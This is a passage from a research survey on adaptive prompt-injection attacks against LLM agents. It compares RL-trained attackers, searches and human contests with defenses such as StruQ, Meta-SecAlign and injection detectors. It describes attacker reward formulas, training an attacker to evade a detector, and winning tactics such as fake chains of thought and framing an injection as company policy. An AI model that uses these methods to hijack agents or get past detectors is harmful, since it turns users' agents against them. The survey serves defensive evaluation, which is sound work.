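| GPT-4o | 14% | 98% | 1% | 56% | 38% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 18% | 63% | 0% | 92% | 10% |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 27% | 26% | 0% | 24% | 77% |

InjecAgent's own attack strings never succeeded more than 5% of the time on these five models. Each trained attacker did very well against the model it was trained on and usually much worse against the others. For GPT-5, Wen and colleagues trained an attacker on GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini together and reached a 72% success rate. They write that they reached at least 80% on every target, but their own figures for GPT-5 and Claude-4-Sonnet are lower. Attacks transferred best within a model family. The attacker trained on Meta-SecAlign-8B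 succeeded in 99% of cases against the 70-billion-parameter version. Two members of the team, Arman Zharmagambetov and Chuan Guo, had helped develop Meta-SecAlign.

InjecAgent is a fairly easy test for an attacker because the agent has only two tools, the one the user needs and the one the attacker wants it to use. On AgentDojo, where the agent has every tool in the setting, RL-Hammer succeeded in 51% of cases against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude-3.5-Sonnet. The better of the two static attacks succeeded in 21% and 12%, respectively. When Wen and colleagues gave the agents the injection tasks as if the user had requested them, GPT-4o completed 63% and Claude-3.5-Sonnet 40%. Many of the failed attacks therefore probably involved tasks that the agent could not do.

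RL-Hammer could also learn to avoid a detector. GPT-4o-mini, used as a detector, initially flagged 85% of RL-Hammer's injections. Once the reward included that detector's output, the share fell to 0%, and the attack still succeeded in 97% of cases against the undefended Llama model. Three other detectors that were not part of the reward also flagged none of the new injections.

A single trained attacker finds only a narrow range of a target's weaknesses, because RL-Hammer tends to settle on one pattern. In one run it learned to be polite, and in another it learned to give firm orders. In the polite run it put the same sentences before and after every malicious instruction, so an attacker could reuse those sentences without the model. When Wen and colleagues rewarded variety, the attacker mostly raised its score with superficial changes, such as different capitalization. A tester would do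 better to train several attackers from different random starts. Variety also matters when developers train a model on the attacks, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 according to *GPT-Red* (2026).

### Keeping the attacker exploring

Yin and colleagues object that RL-Hammer's use of an easy target doubles the number of training queries and may lead the attacker to learn tactics that do not suit the defended model. Their attack, PISmith, trains the attacker only against the defended model and changes GRPO to address two problems.

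Under plain GRPO, the attacker stops exploring too soon. After a few lucky successes, it repeats their wording, and its entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens, falls. The injections in a group soon become near copies of one another, and if they all fail, the advantages are zero again. PISmith adds an entropy bonus that applies only when entropy drops below 0.5 and is larger when successes are rare. A bonus that was always on would push the attacker toward gibberish.

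The other problem is that failures outnumber successes and dominate the update. A failure rules out one wording, whereas a success reveals a weakness that the attacker can exploit again. PISmith therefore multiplies the advantage of each success by a weight that depends on the group's average reward:

γ(r̄) = 1 + 4 × (0.5 − r̄)/0.5 if r̄ < 0.5, and 1 otherwise

In the group with one success in ten, r̄ is 0.1 and the weight is 4.2, so the successful note's advantage rises from 3 to 12.6, while the failed notes stay at −0.33. The weight falls to 1 once half the injections succeed. Weighting can't help a group with no successes, because the group has no positive advantage to multiply, so the attacker also needs the entropy bonus.

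Yin and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100 cases from one question-answering dataset. They tested it on the 13 tool-free datasets that Geng and colleagues had used. Against Meta-SecAlign-8B, the averages were:

| Attack | ASR@1 | ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed template | 7% | not reported |
| Best search | 21% | not reported |
| Plain GRPO | 5% | 13% |
| RL-Hammer | 48% | 70% |
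| PISmith | 87% | 100% |

Geng and colleagues designed the best search, which used an average of 114 queries per case. It succeeded in only 2% of cases on one long-document dataset, where the user's prompt tells the model to output only the answer. On the same dataset, RL-Hammer succeeded in 1% of cases and PISmith in 61%.

PISmith's average ASR@1 fell to 57% without the extra weight on successes and to 9% without the entropy bonus. Raising the maximum weight from 5 to 10 cut the ASR@1 to 20%. DAPO, a variant of GRPO from research on reasoning, reached only 14% because it skips groups in which every reward is the same, which discards nearly all the training data under a strong defense.

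These differences make a failed training run weak evidence that a defense is robust. Plain GRPO reached 5% and PISmith reached 87%, although both used the same starting model, the same cases and the same number of queries against the same target. A developer who had picked the wrong maximum weight would have measured 20%.

The comparison probably favors PISmith slightly. The searches also used the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write injections, and Hofer and colleagues had found that a stronger attacker model can greatly improve a search. PISmith was also given its basic approach, since the prompt for all the trained attackers in this test included an instruction to present the injection as a recent update to the facts the user had asked about.

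Yin and colleagues trained PISmith on AgentDojo's office tasks and tested it on the full benchmark, which includes the training cases. The ASR@1 was 62% on GPT-4o-mini and 64% on GPT-4.1-nano, but only 24% on GPT-5-nano, where no static attack exceeded 2%. To find out whether GPT-5-nano was more robust or the training was too narrow, they added coding tasks from AgentDyn to the training data. The ASR@1 on AgentDojo rose from 24% to 52% and the ASR@10 from 38% to 75%, so much of the model's apparent robustness was due to the attacker's limited training.

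Broader training data also helped the attacker against Meta-SecAlign-8B. With 300 training cases from three datasets, the average ASR@1 rose from 87% to 99%. But the two added datasets were among the 13 used for testing, so part of that gain may not carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

### Utility and resistance to PISmith

Yin and colleagues also attacked seven other defenses, this time with Qwen3-4B as the target. The results for six of them, averaged over the 13 datasets, were:

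| Defense | Utility | ASR, best search | ASR@1, PISmith | ASR@10, PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 99% | 92% | 100% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 74% | 97% | 91% | 99% |
| PromptArmor | 74% | 92% | 92% | 100% |
| PIGuard | 72% | 79% | 82% | 92% |
| PromptGuard | 66% | 92% | 89% | 96% |
| DataFilter | 63% | 58% | 49% | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | 55% | 45% | 52% | 63% |

PromptArmor has a separate language model find and remove injections. Like prompt sandwiching, it preserved utility but gave almost no protection against PISmith. DataFilter and Data Sentinel lowered the attack success rate more but also reduced utility. Yin and colleagues conclude that current defenses cannot both preserve utility and withstand adaptive attacks. Their conclusion does not cover system-level defenses such as CaMeL, which they did not test and consider unsuitable for tasks without tools.

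The averages make Data Sentinel look better than it is, because its low average ASR comes partly from tasks on which it blocked almost everything. On a task that involves finding a passage in a long document, PISmith's ASR@1 was only 2%, but utility had fallen from 100% to 8%. On the four short question-answering and summarization datasets, where Data Sentinel's utility was at least 98%, PISmith's ASR@1 was between 77% and 91%.

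PISmith's large advantage over search also disappears on most of these defenses. A single PISmith attempt did about as well as the best search against PromptArmor, PIGuard and PromptGuard, and worse against DataFilter. Ma and colleagues found that AutoDojo beat RL-Hammer and PISmith against eight defenses on AgentDojo, even when those two had their full published training. Reinforcement learning is most clearly worth the training it requires when a target, such as Meta-SecAlign, resists nearly all search attacks.

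### More feedback from each attempt

When successes are rare, an attacker can also learn more from its failures. In the reinforcement-learning attack by Nasr and colleagues, the attacker model suggests an injection, receives a score and suggests another, while GRPO also updates its weights. The attacker can therefore improve both within a session and across training. Some of the scores were based on perplexity, which usually differs between two failed injections, so GRPO can still assign unequal advantages within a group of failures. Yin and colleagues point out that the attacker's code and some technical details are not public, which makes its results hard to reproduce.

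Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, get graded feedback from a language model instead. Their attack, AutoInject, keeps the best text it has found so far. A feedback model, usually GPT-4o-mini, reads each new attempt beside that text and estimates the probability that the new one is more likely to succeed. The reward for each attempt is:

R = 0.7 × r_attack + 0.3 × r_user + γ × r_compare

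The term r_attack is 1 if the agent carries out the injection task, r_user is 1 if it completes the user task, and r_compare is the feedback model's estimate. The weight γ, which is unrelated to PISmith's γ, falls from 0.8 to 0.1 as the attack uses up its queries, so the attacker learns mostly from the feedback model's estimates at first and mostly from the agent's actions later.

Rewarding completion of the user task makes the attack harder to notice. A note that makes the choir assistant send the remark but omit the rehearsal time earns 0.7 before the comparison term, while one that gets the remark sent and the question answered earns 1.0. However, the attacker must be able to see whether the assistant completed the user's task, which is realistic when practicing on their own copy but not when attacking a stranger's assistant.

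AutoInject is closer to a search than RL-Hammer and PISmith are, because it trains afresh for each pair of user task and injection task, with at most 260 queries. Its 1.5-billion-parameter attacker model also has a smaller job: it writes a suffix of up to 30 tokens to follow a fixed AgentDojo template. The ASR per case was:

| Target | Best template | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 23.6% | 58.0% |
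| GPT-4o-mini | 22.9% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 20.5% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 1.6% | 11.5% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet (banking only) | 5.7% | 12.6% |

AutoInject could try many suffixes on each case, which explains some of its lead over the templates. But a random search with the same reward and query budget reached only 34.0% on Gemini-2.5-Flash, so training the attacker also helped.

AutoInject's feedback model and training helped mainly against the harder target, GPT-5-nano. In the banking setting, the full attack succeeded against it in 36.6% of cases, compared with 25.0% without the feedback model, 19.4% without weight updates, and 17.4% without either. Against GPT-4.1-nano, the full attack succeeded in 97.7% of cases, but sampling suffixes from the untrained model still succeeded in 90.5%.

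With AutoInject, GPT-5-nano's utility under attack was 90.2%, compared with 80.4% without an attack. An attack is unlikely to have improved the agent by that much. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr attribute the gain to the reward for completing the user task, but their counting method also contributes. If no attack succeeds on a case, they count the user task as completed if the agent completed it in any attempt, whereas a normal utility test gives the agent only one.

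On Meta-SecAlign-70B, AutoInject succeeded in seven of 32 cases (21.9%) from the hardest AgentDojo tasks, while none of the six templates succeeded in more than one. Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary search had reached 96% against the same model on other AgentDojo cases, with a larger query budget and a stronger attacker model. The 21.9% is therefore probably far below what a stronger attack could achieve.

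### Retraining for each defense

A trained attacker adapts to a defense only while it is training on that defense. Running a finished attacker on a new defense is close to running a static attack, and the result can be misleading. Wen and colleagues trained one attacker only on the undefended Llama model. It succeeded in 100% of cases on that model but in 2% on Meta-SecAlign-70B, which another of their attackers broke 99% of the time.

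Attacker models can overfit to tasks as well as to target models. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr trained RL-Hammer on AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-5-nano as the target, then tested it on eight cases from all four AgentDojo settings. Against GPT-5-nano, it succeeded on the two banking cases and failed on the other six. Longer or broader training might have helped, since they used only 3,900 training queries, compared with about 99,000 injections in Wen and colleagues' own experiments.

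Some developers of defenses now train a new attacker for every model they test. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) does this for the undefended and defended versions of each target, and gives the attacker its best earlier suffix for the same case. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) trains separate RL-Hammer attackers and describes a case where the user asks only to open a recipe page, but the injection contains an instruction to transfer $500. After 20 passes of training, the attack worked on the undefended Llama-3.1-8B but not on the defended version. This single case cannot establish whether the defense was strong or the attacker needed different training.

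Retraining is expensive, and an outsider may not be able to do it. Wen and colleagues warn that a commercial provider could notice the huge number of malicious queries and ban the account. A developer testing its own product does not risk a ban, so it can run a stronger attack than many outsiders could.

Most of the evidence comes from small or older models. Yin and colleagues attacked open models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and the smaller versions of commercial ones. Wen and colleagues' strongest targets were GPT-5 and Claude-4-Sonnet, both released in 2025. *Heads of Security* (2026) has since trained RL-Hammer attackers against the newer GPT-5.6-Luna. Larger models may also fail differently. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr found that Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently asked for clarification before acting, a behavior AgentDojo cannot handle because it is designed for agents that act immediately.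 They suggest that training models to ask for confirmation before sensitive actions may be an effective defense.

Scoring is a smaller concern. InjecAgent and AgentDojo use programs to check the agent's actions, but PISmith's results on the 13 datasets depend on GPT-4o-mini as a judge. Two people labeled 200 of the answers and disagreed with the judge on four, all of which it had wrongly counted as successes. Yin and colleagues conclude that the false positive rate is at most 2%, but they divided by all 200 answers instead of only the failed attacks, so the true rate is higher. The judge's errors could hardly explain an ASR@1 of 87%, but they matter more for ASR@10 against a strong defense, because false positives add up over the ten attempts.

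## Human attackers compared with automated ones

Gradient attacks, searches and trained attacker models all run without a person writing the injections. Nasr and colleagues also held a public contest in which people attacked many of the same agents that their evolutionary search attacked, which allows a rough comparison.

### The contest

More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges built from AgentDojo. Each challenge paired one user task with one injection task. Competitors submitted injections through a web page and watched the agent run live, and the software then reported whether the attack had worked. A success earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens in the injection. The shortest successful injection on each challenge also earned $200, which a rival could take by finding a shorter one. The seven highest scorers won between $250 and $8,000.

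The organizers hid the models behind pseudonyms and did not tell competitors that a defense might be present. For each defense they ran two challenges with the same pair of tasks, one with the defense and one without. Competitors could therefore adapt only to the agent's visible behavior, so they had less information than an attacker is assumed to have under Kerckhoffs's principle. The contest also had a stricter success criterion than the automated search, because an injection scored only if the agent completed the user task too. The main published results count only the injection task.

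Nasr and colleagues report that competitors beat every challenge, but they also list success rates of 0.0% against some individual models, such as GPT-5 in the travel setting. Either attacks on those models succeeded so rarely that the rate rounded to 0.0%, or a challenge counted as beaten once an attack succeeded against any of its models.

### The 29 shared scenarios

The human contest and the automated search shared 29 scenarios, each combining a pair of tasks with a particular model and defense. Participants together broke all 29, while the search broke 69% within 800 queries per scenario. Only three participants tried all 29. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two broke fewer than the search did.

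The search succeeded in 20 scenarios (69%), about two fewer than the best individual, so one strong competitor and one run of the search came close to a tie. People also put more effort into some scenarios than others, and Nasr and colleagues say that a fixed number of attempts per scenario would have given a more reliable result.

The 100% is less decisive than it looks, because a scenario counted as broken if anyone broke it, and a large crowd (though usually fewer than 500 people) tried each one. Suppose each of 200 people independently has a 2% chance of breaking a scenario. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%, even though almost everyone fails. Nasr and colleagues also call people more query-efficient, since the best participant needed as few as 50 queries, but if 200 people make 50 queries each, the agent runs 10,000 times.

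The search, by contrast, ran only once per scenario, with no restarts. Nasr and colleagues report that runs varied a lot and mostly stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so several short runs would probably break more scenarios than one long run. How many more depends on why the search failed on the other nine. If every scenario had the same 69% chance of being broken in each run, three runs would break about 97% of them, since 1 − 0.31³ ≈ 0.97. If those nine needed an idea that the search never generates, extra runs would not break them. Nasr and colleagues believe that parallel runs would reach a high ASR against GPT-5 Mini, one of the harder targets, but they did not test this. They also saw no completely new strategy in the search's output.

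### Success per submission

Contest organizers can also divide the successful submissions by all submissions. On this measure, some defenses seem to make agents easier to attack:

| Defense and model | ASR per submission, no defense | ASR per submission, with defense |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.3% | 23.8% |
| Delimiters, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.8% | 43.7% |
| ProtectAI, Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking | 12.8% | 32.5% |
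| Prompt sandwiching, Grok 4 | 14.3% | 7.8% |
| MELON, Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking | 11.1% | 0.4% |

Nasr and colleagues list 30 pairings of model and defense. The rate was higher with the defense than without it in 17 of them and lower in 10.

PromptGuard is a filter, so it can hardly have made Gemini more susceptible to injections. More likely, the two challenges drew different people or different amounts of effort. Nasr and colleagues note that competitors ranged from experts to beginners, and that some may have submitted repeatedly, perhaps with a script. The scoring rule probably distorted the rate as well, because competitors who had already won a challenge had a reason to keep submitting shorter versions.

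A change in the mix of people attacking can make an effective defense appear to increase attack success. Suppose experts succeed with 40% of their submissions against an undefended agent and 30% against a defended one, while beginners succeed with 2% and 1%. The undefended challenge receives 100 submissions from experts and 900 from beginners, of which 58 (5.8%) succeed. The defended challenge looks harder, so beginners give up sooner and experts stay longer, and each group sends 300 submissions. Of these 600, 93 (15.5%) succeed. The overall success rate nearly triples even though the defense lowers the rate for both groups.

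The success rate also depends on whether it is calculated per attempt or per submission. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later three-week contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models for $40,000 in prizes. An injection usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the reply to the user. Participants could try an injection as often as they liked before submitting it for judging. They succeeded 8,648 times, which is 3.2% of their 271,588 attempts or 12.8% of their 67,634 submissions.

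Neither rate measures how many scenarios people could break. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate in the contest, at 0.5% per attempt, yet participants broke it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%).

Dziemian and colleagues did more to make their rates comparable between models. They gave each participant a different set of random pseudonyms for the models, so the model a person saw first was effectively random. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers each, and the number of attackers had no clear relation to the ASR. Their ranking of models is therefore more trustworthy than a comparison between two challenges in the earlier contest, though they too warn against treating the absolute rates as measures of real-world security.

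### Comparisons from 2026

OpenAI has since published a comparison in which automated attacks did better than human ones. *GPT-Red* describes an attacker model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning against many defending models, using about as much computation as it spends on reinforcement learning for a production model. The test used the scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. The researchers removed the human-written injection from each scenario and had a model write a new one.

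GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the human average when it wrote a single injection without access to the target. It did much better when it could test drafts on the target first. GPT-Red had the highest average ASR and substantially outperformed the human attackers.

This reverses the order that Nasr and colleagues found, but on a different measure. An average describes the typical attack, whereas the 100% in the earlier study came from the best attack anyone found on each scenario. OpenAI also ran the test on its own target, and GPT-Red had trained against earlier OpenAI models, possibly including GPT-5.1. *GPT-Red* cautions that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that the model misses.

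So it is no longer generally true that people beat programs. On scenarios someone has already written, a well-funded attacker model can now do better than the average human competitor. For agents with an added defense such as a detector, the 29 scenarios are still the more relevant comparison, and on those the best person and the automated search performed nearly equally well. Most defense teams also have nothing comparable to GPT-Red. Developers still pay for human attacks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of the contest that Dziemian and colleagues began, the latest in August 2026, and the model's developer is helping to fund a separate bounty for injections against production agents.

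### Human strategies as starting points for programs

People can also supply the ideas that an automated attack then refines. Dziemian and colleagues used language models to label the strategies in the contest's attacks, grouped similar ones, and checked the results by hand to reach a list of 27. A fake chain of thought, which is text that imitates the model's own reasoning, had the highest ASR, at 4.3% per attempt. The next two strategies had ASRs of 4.1% and 4.0%. GPT-Red also arrived at the fake chain of thought during its training.

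A few people wrote most of the attacks that worked widely. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical injections that succeeded across several scenarios and models. One person wrote all 63 injections in the largest group, telling the agent it was inside a simulation with a control panel. These injections worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Three other people each wrote all of another group. A large contest may be useful mainly because it finds these people.

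IterInject, the search by Chen and colleagues, takes its starting templates from the 27 strategies. It did far better with these templates on the task described earlier, and also on a harder one in which the agent had to find private data and then send it out. On the harder task, revision alone succeeded in 11% of cases, the templates alone in 19%, and the two together in 34%. In some of the nine scenarios where Nasr and colleagues' search failed, a better starting point might likewise have helped more than a longer run.

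Reusing the exact text of human attacks is less effective, because a saved injection is a static attack. When OpenAI replayed the contest's injections against GPT-5.6, none truly succeeded, while GPT-Red, writing new ones for the same scenarios, still had an ASR of just under 4%. (OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.)

How well a saved attack transfers also depends on which model it originally broke. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful injections on all the models. The 44 that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others, but none of those that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. The public release contains 95 attacks on Qwen, all of which failed on every closed model. These are among the weaker attacks in the collection, so a team would probably do better to start a search from the descriptions of the 27 strategies.

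### When to use human testers

Human testers are unnecessary for a defense that an automated attack has already broken. They are most useful when automated attacks fail, because the developer then has to find out whether the defense is strong or the programs did not try the right attack. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) compares the instructions that human and automated testers receive. It finds that people can use their own judgment to turn context into an attack, whereas automated testers need detailed descriptions of attack methods but can work with any interface. Human time is therefore better spent on a defense with a new mechanism, for which nobody has written such descriptions, than on another detector of a familiar kind.

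A company about to give an agent access to customers' money also has good reason to pay skilled human attackers, even if every automated attack has failed. Nasr and colleagues recommend that such companies tell the testers about every defense in the system, although they did not do this in their own contest.

A small academic team can hire a few experts instead of running a contest. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) tested a defense that turns untrusted text into an image before the model reads it. They recruited seven experienced testers through a specialist company for a total of 144 hours, which cost about $20,000. The testers could submit an injection as text or as an image, and they saw the agent's reply and tool calls. Of the 2,894 injections they submitted, 386 worked on at least one model, or about $52 per working injection.

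Zhang and colleagues then pooled these with injections from a reinforcement-learning attack and an automated search. They replayed the whole pool against six models, with and without the defense, and counted a case as broken if any injection worked. The experts had attacked only four of the six models, so replaying the pool also tested their injections on the other two. Because the attacks were pooled, the team did not have to decide in advance whether people or programs were the stronger attackers.

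Teams with less money can still do some of this themselves. Nasr and colleagues advise researchers to attack their own defense by hand, because they are often best placed to know its weaknesses, and to publish the code with a simple interface so that others can attack it too. Teams can also run an automated search several times, starting each time from a different human strategy. *AutoPI* (2026) presents an attack designed for variety. The attack works from a taxonomy of injection techniques and turns a benchmark's fixed templates into an adaptive test. The paper treats the number of distinct successful techniques as a separate result, because a search can reach a high ASR by repeating a single trick.

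Researchers who attack their own defense may stop too early, so at least one tester should be someone who did not build it. Hiring an expert for two eight-hour days would cost roughly $2,200 at the rate Zhang and colleagues paid, about $140 an hour.

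## How each type of defense fails when the attack is tuned to it

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defenses separately, using whichever methods they expected to work best against each. Ten of the defenses protect against prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, protect against jailbreaks, and their benchmark is HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests.

| Defense | Benchmark | Attack | Static or original ASR | Adaptive ASR |
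|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | AgentDojo | Search, human | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | AgentDojo | Search, human | 21% | 95% |
| RPO (jailbreaks) | HarmBench | RL, gradient | – | 98% (RL), 96% (gradient) |
| Circuit Breakers (jailbreaks) | HarmBench | RL | – | 100% |
| StruQ | Alpaca (no tools) | RL | 9% (TAP), 58% (GCG) | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | AgentDojo | Search, human | 5% | 96% |
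| Protect AI | AgentDojo | Search, human | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | AgentDojo | Search, human | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | AgentDojo | Search, human | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | AgentDojo | Search, human | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | OpenPromptInjection (no tools) | RL | At most 6% missed, with one exception | Over 80% accuracy on the injected task |
| MELON | AgentDojo | Search, human | 0% | 89% |

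In the AgentDojo rows, the static figure is for the "important instructions" template and the adaptive figure for the evolutionary search, which used up to 800 queries per case. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, except in the row for Meta-SecAlign, which is itself a model. The original figures for StruQ and Data Sentinel come from their developers' papers, *StruQ* (2024) and *DataSentinel* (2025). Nasr and colleagues show the earlier figures for the two jailbreak defenses only in a chart.

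The table can't be used to rank the defenses, because the benchmarks, attacks and definitions of success differ. Even the AgentDojo rows are not fully comparable, because Nasr and colleagues left out some tasks for Protect AI. In those tasks, it wrongly flagged the secret the attacker wanted to steal as an attack and removed it, which made the injection task impossible.

Some of these defenses did little even against the static template. The template succeeded in 30% of cases on Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defense. Spotlighting and Model Armor each lowered the ASR by two points, and PromptGuard lowered it by four. Nasr and colleagues mention static success rates "as low as 1%" for the prompting defenses, but in their detailed results the 1% is for spotlighting combined with Meta-SecAlign, which alone had a static ASR of only 5%.

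### Prompting

Spotlighting, which puts delimiters around untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching both assume that an injection competes with the user's task for the model's attention, and that emphasizing the task will therefore make the model more likely to follow it.

An attacker can keep the injection task from competing with the user task by presenting it as a step of that task, as the search did with its fake access check. In the choir example, the stranger might write in the note that the secretary confirms rehearsal times only after receiving a certain email. Repeating the woman's question then gives the assistant another reason to send the email. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference in the kinds of attack that worked with and without these defenses. The defenses also barely slowed the search. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries before the first success was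 13 with no defense and 14 with either spotlighting or sandwiching. Competitors in the human contest produced 265 successful injections against spotlighting and 178 against sandwiching.

Prompting did a little better in tests by Ma and colleagues, who put a one-sentence reminder before every tool output telling the agent not to carry out instructions in it. On DeepSeek-v4-Flash, the reminder cut AutoDojo's ASR from 16.5% to 5.9% and left utility unchanged at 89.5%. On GPT-4o-mini, it cut the ASR only from 52.4% to 40.4%. AutoDojo has a small attack budget, so a reminder this short may be worth including against an attacker with few attempts. These results give no reason to expect it to stop a persistent attacker.

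### Training on known attacks

StruQ uses special tokens to mark where the data begins and ends, and a filter strips those tokens from incoming text so that an attacker can't forge them. Like SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign, StruQ depends on the model generalizing from the simulated injections in its training data to the ones an attacker invents.

*StruQ* reported early signs that this generalization was incomplete. Training lowered TAP's attack success rate on a Llama model from 97% to 9%, but GCG's only from 97% to 58%, and the paper states that the model is "not completely immune" to such attacks. Of the injections that TAP generated against the StruQ models, 68% were closely related in meaning to the user's instruction, whereas handwritten attacks used the same text whatever the user had asked.

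Nasr and colleagues then broke StruQ in every case they tried. Their attacker model mostly imitated a system prompt. In one example, it claimed that the word the attacker wanted in the output was a validation code that the software expected at the start of the answer. The special tokens still correctly marked this text as data, but the defended model obeyed it anyway.

*SecAlign* (2024), the next version of StruQ, reported that it cut the ASR of optimization-based attacks to less than a quarter of StruQ's, and suggested that models secure against prompt injection might be possible. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) repeated the GCG test with more varied user and injection tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, GCG's success against SecAlign had been reported as 0, but it reached 0.72 on one of the two new benchmarks. Against StruQ it exceeded 0.80 on both.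 These results came from ordinary GCG, so changing the tasks was enough to expose the weakness. GCG attacks adapted to the two defenses scored even higher.

Meta-SecAlign is also less effective on material unlike its training data. *LocalAlign* (2026) measured an ASR of 1.44% when the test resembled the training data. On Qasper, a set of questions about scientific papers, the ASR was 45.0% for a Llama-3.1 model with the same defense, and it rose to 56.0% when the attacks were adapted.

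An injection can also differ from a model's training data in its timing. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested injections that lie dormant until a later, harmless message from the user triggers them. Over 2,002 AgentDojo episodes, Meta-SecAlign-70B stopped every injection that asked for immediate action, but 11.8% of the delayed ones succeeded, all on the second turn. Meta-SecAlign had been trained only on single turns. By the second turn, the planted instruction was part of the conversation history, and the new message came from the user, whom the model was trained to trust.

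Other groups have since confirmed that Meta-SecAlign does badly against a search or a trained attacker. *SecOPD* (2026) tested it on SEP, a benchmark of whether models keep instructions and data apart. Fixed attacks succeeded in 28.9% of cases, compared with 99.4% on the undefended model. A PISmith attacker trained on the defended model succeeded in 94.0%, compared with 97.9% on the undefended model. In *SecPO* (2026), a genetic search, TAP and PISmith each succeeded in 84.6% to 95.1% of cases. The first two had up to 800 attempts per case, and PISmith had ten. Both papers propose rival training methods and benefit if Meta-SecAlign looks weak, but their results agree with those of Nasr and colleagues. *Claudini* (2026) used AI agents to invent suffix-optimization algorithms on unrelated models and reached a 100% success rate against Meta-SecAlign-70B.

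Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, offer a partial explanation. They looked for the rules that defended models had learned by giving them harmless text only. In one test, they put two unrelated exam questions in a single prompt and counted how often the model refused each one:

| Model | Refused first question | Refused second question |
|---|---|---|
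| Llama-3, undefended | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama-3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, undefended | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The defended models had apparently learned to treat later instructions as suspicious. That rule works on training data where the simulated injection comes last. The same flaw made SecAlign's agent nearly useless on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues did not measure attack success, but a model that judges an instruction by its position has not learned to judge who wrote it, so an attacker who can choose where and how the injection appears may still succeed.

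### Detectors

Model Armor is a commercial filter from Google, which has not published its design. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are classifiers trained on harmless text and known attacks. Most known injections read as commands, so a classifier trained on them can do well by recognizing commands.

The search by Nasr and colleagues found injections that don't look like commands. One that passed Protect AI's detector was worded as a company record-keeping policy that required anyone rescheduling a meeting to delete a certain file. The text is obviously malicious only to a reader who knows what the user asked for. A detector strict enough to flag it would also flag many genuine office notes.

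The detectors did force the attacker to use more queries. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries before the first success rose from 13 to 21 with PromptGuard, 22 with Model Armor, 30 with Protect AI and 46 with PIGuard. These medians exclude the cases the search never broke, but even 46 queries is few for an automated attack.

The two detectors that did most against the static template also cost the most utility. Nasr and colleagues measured utility over all of AgentDojo's user tasks:

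| Detector | Utility, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Utility, GPT-5 Mini | Utility, Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 72% | 57% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 77% | 58% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 61% | 51% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 42% | 29% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 54% | 31% |

With Protect AI or PIGuard, the Gemini agent completed 38 of 97 user tasks instead of 72. PromptGuard barely reduced the number of tasks completed by any of the three models, but it also stopped almost no attacks. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the stricter detectors would keep their slight robustness if tuned to an acceptable rate of false alarms.

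A defense can reduce an agent's utility without protecting it. Ma and colleagues found that PIGuard's results varied widely between AgentDojo's settings. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, PIGuard did not reduce utility in the banking setting but gave little protection there. In the travel setting, it cut the attack success rate from 35.0% to 8.6%, but utility fell from 65% to 25%. With DeepSeek-v4-Flash, utility in the travel setting fell from 80% to 5%, while the attack success rate stayed at about 12%.

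Ma and colleagues' second benchmark, AgentDyn, has longer and more open-ended tasks. Without the Protect AI detector, the GPT-4o-mini agent completed 28 of 60 user tasks, and AutoDojo's injections succeeded in 59.1% of cases. With the detector, the agent completed one task, yet the injections still succeeded in 19.1% of cases.

Li and colleagues tested why detectors raise false alarms. Protect AI flagged 13.8% of ordinary harmless prompts, but 53.9% of a set of 113 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks. When they removed those words, it flagged 23.8% of the set. LakeraGuard, a commercial detector, flagged 58.5% of the set with the words and 47.7% without. Li and colleagues say that a single such word can raise false refusals by up to 50%, but that figure compares two different sets of prompts. On the same prompts, the largest change was 30 points, for Protect AI. That is still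 a large effect, and it helps explain why Protect AI blocks harmless text containing these words and why attackers can evade it by avoiding them.

Ma and colleagues think it is worth retraining a detector on the injections that got past it, because the detector would then recognize more varied attacks. But they point out that AutoDojo would run again on the retrained detector and search for injections that still pass.

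### Secret checks

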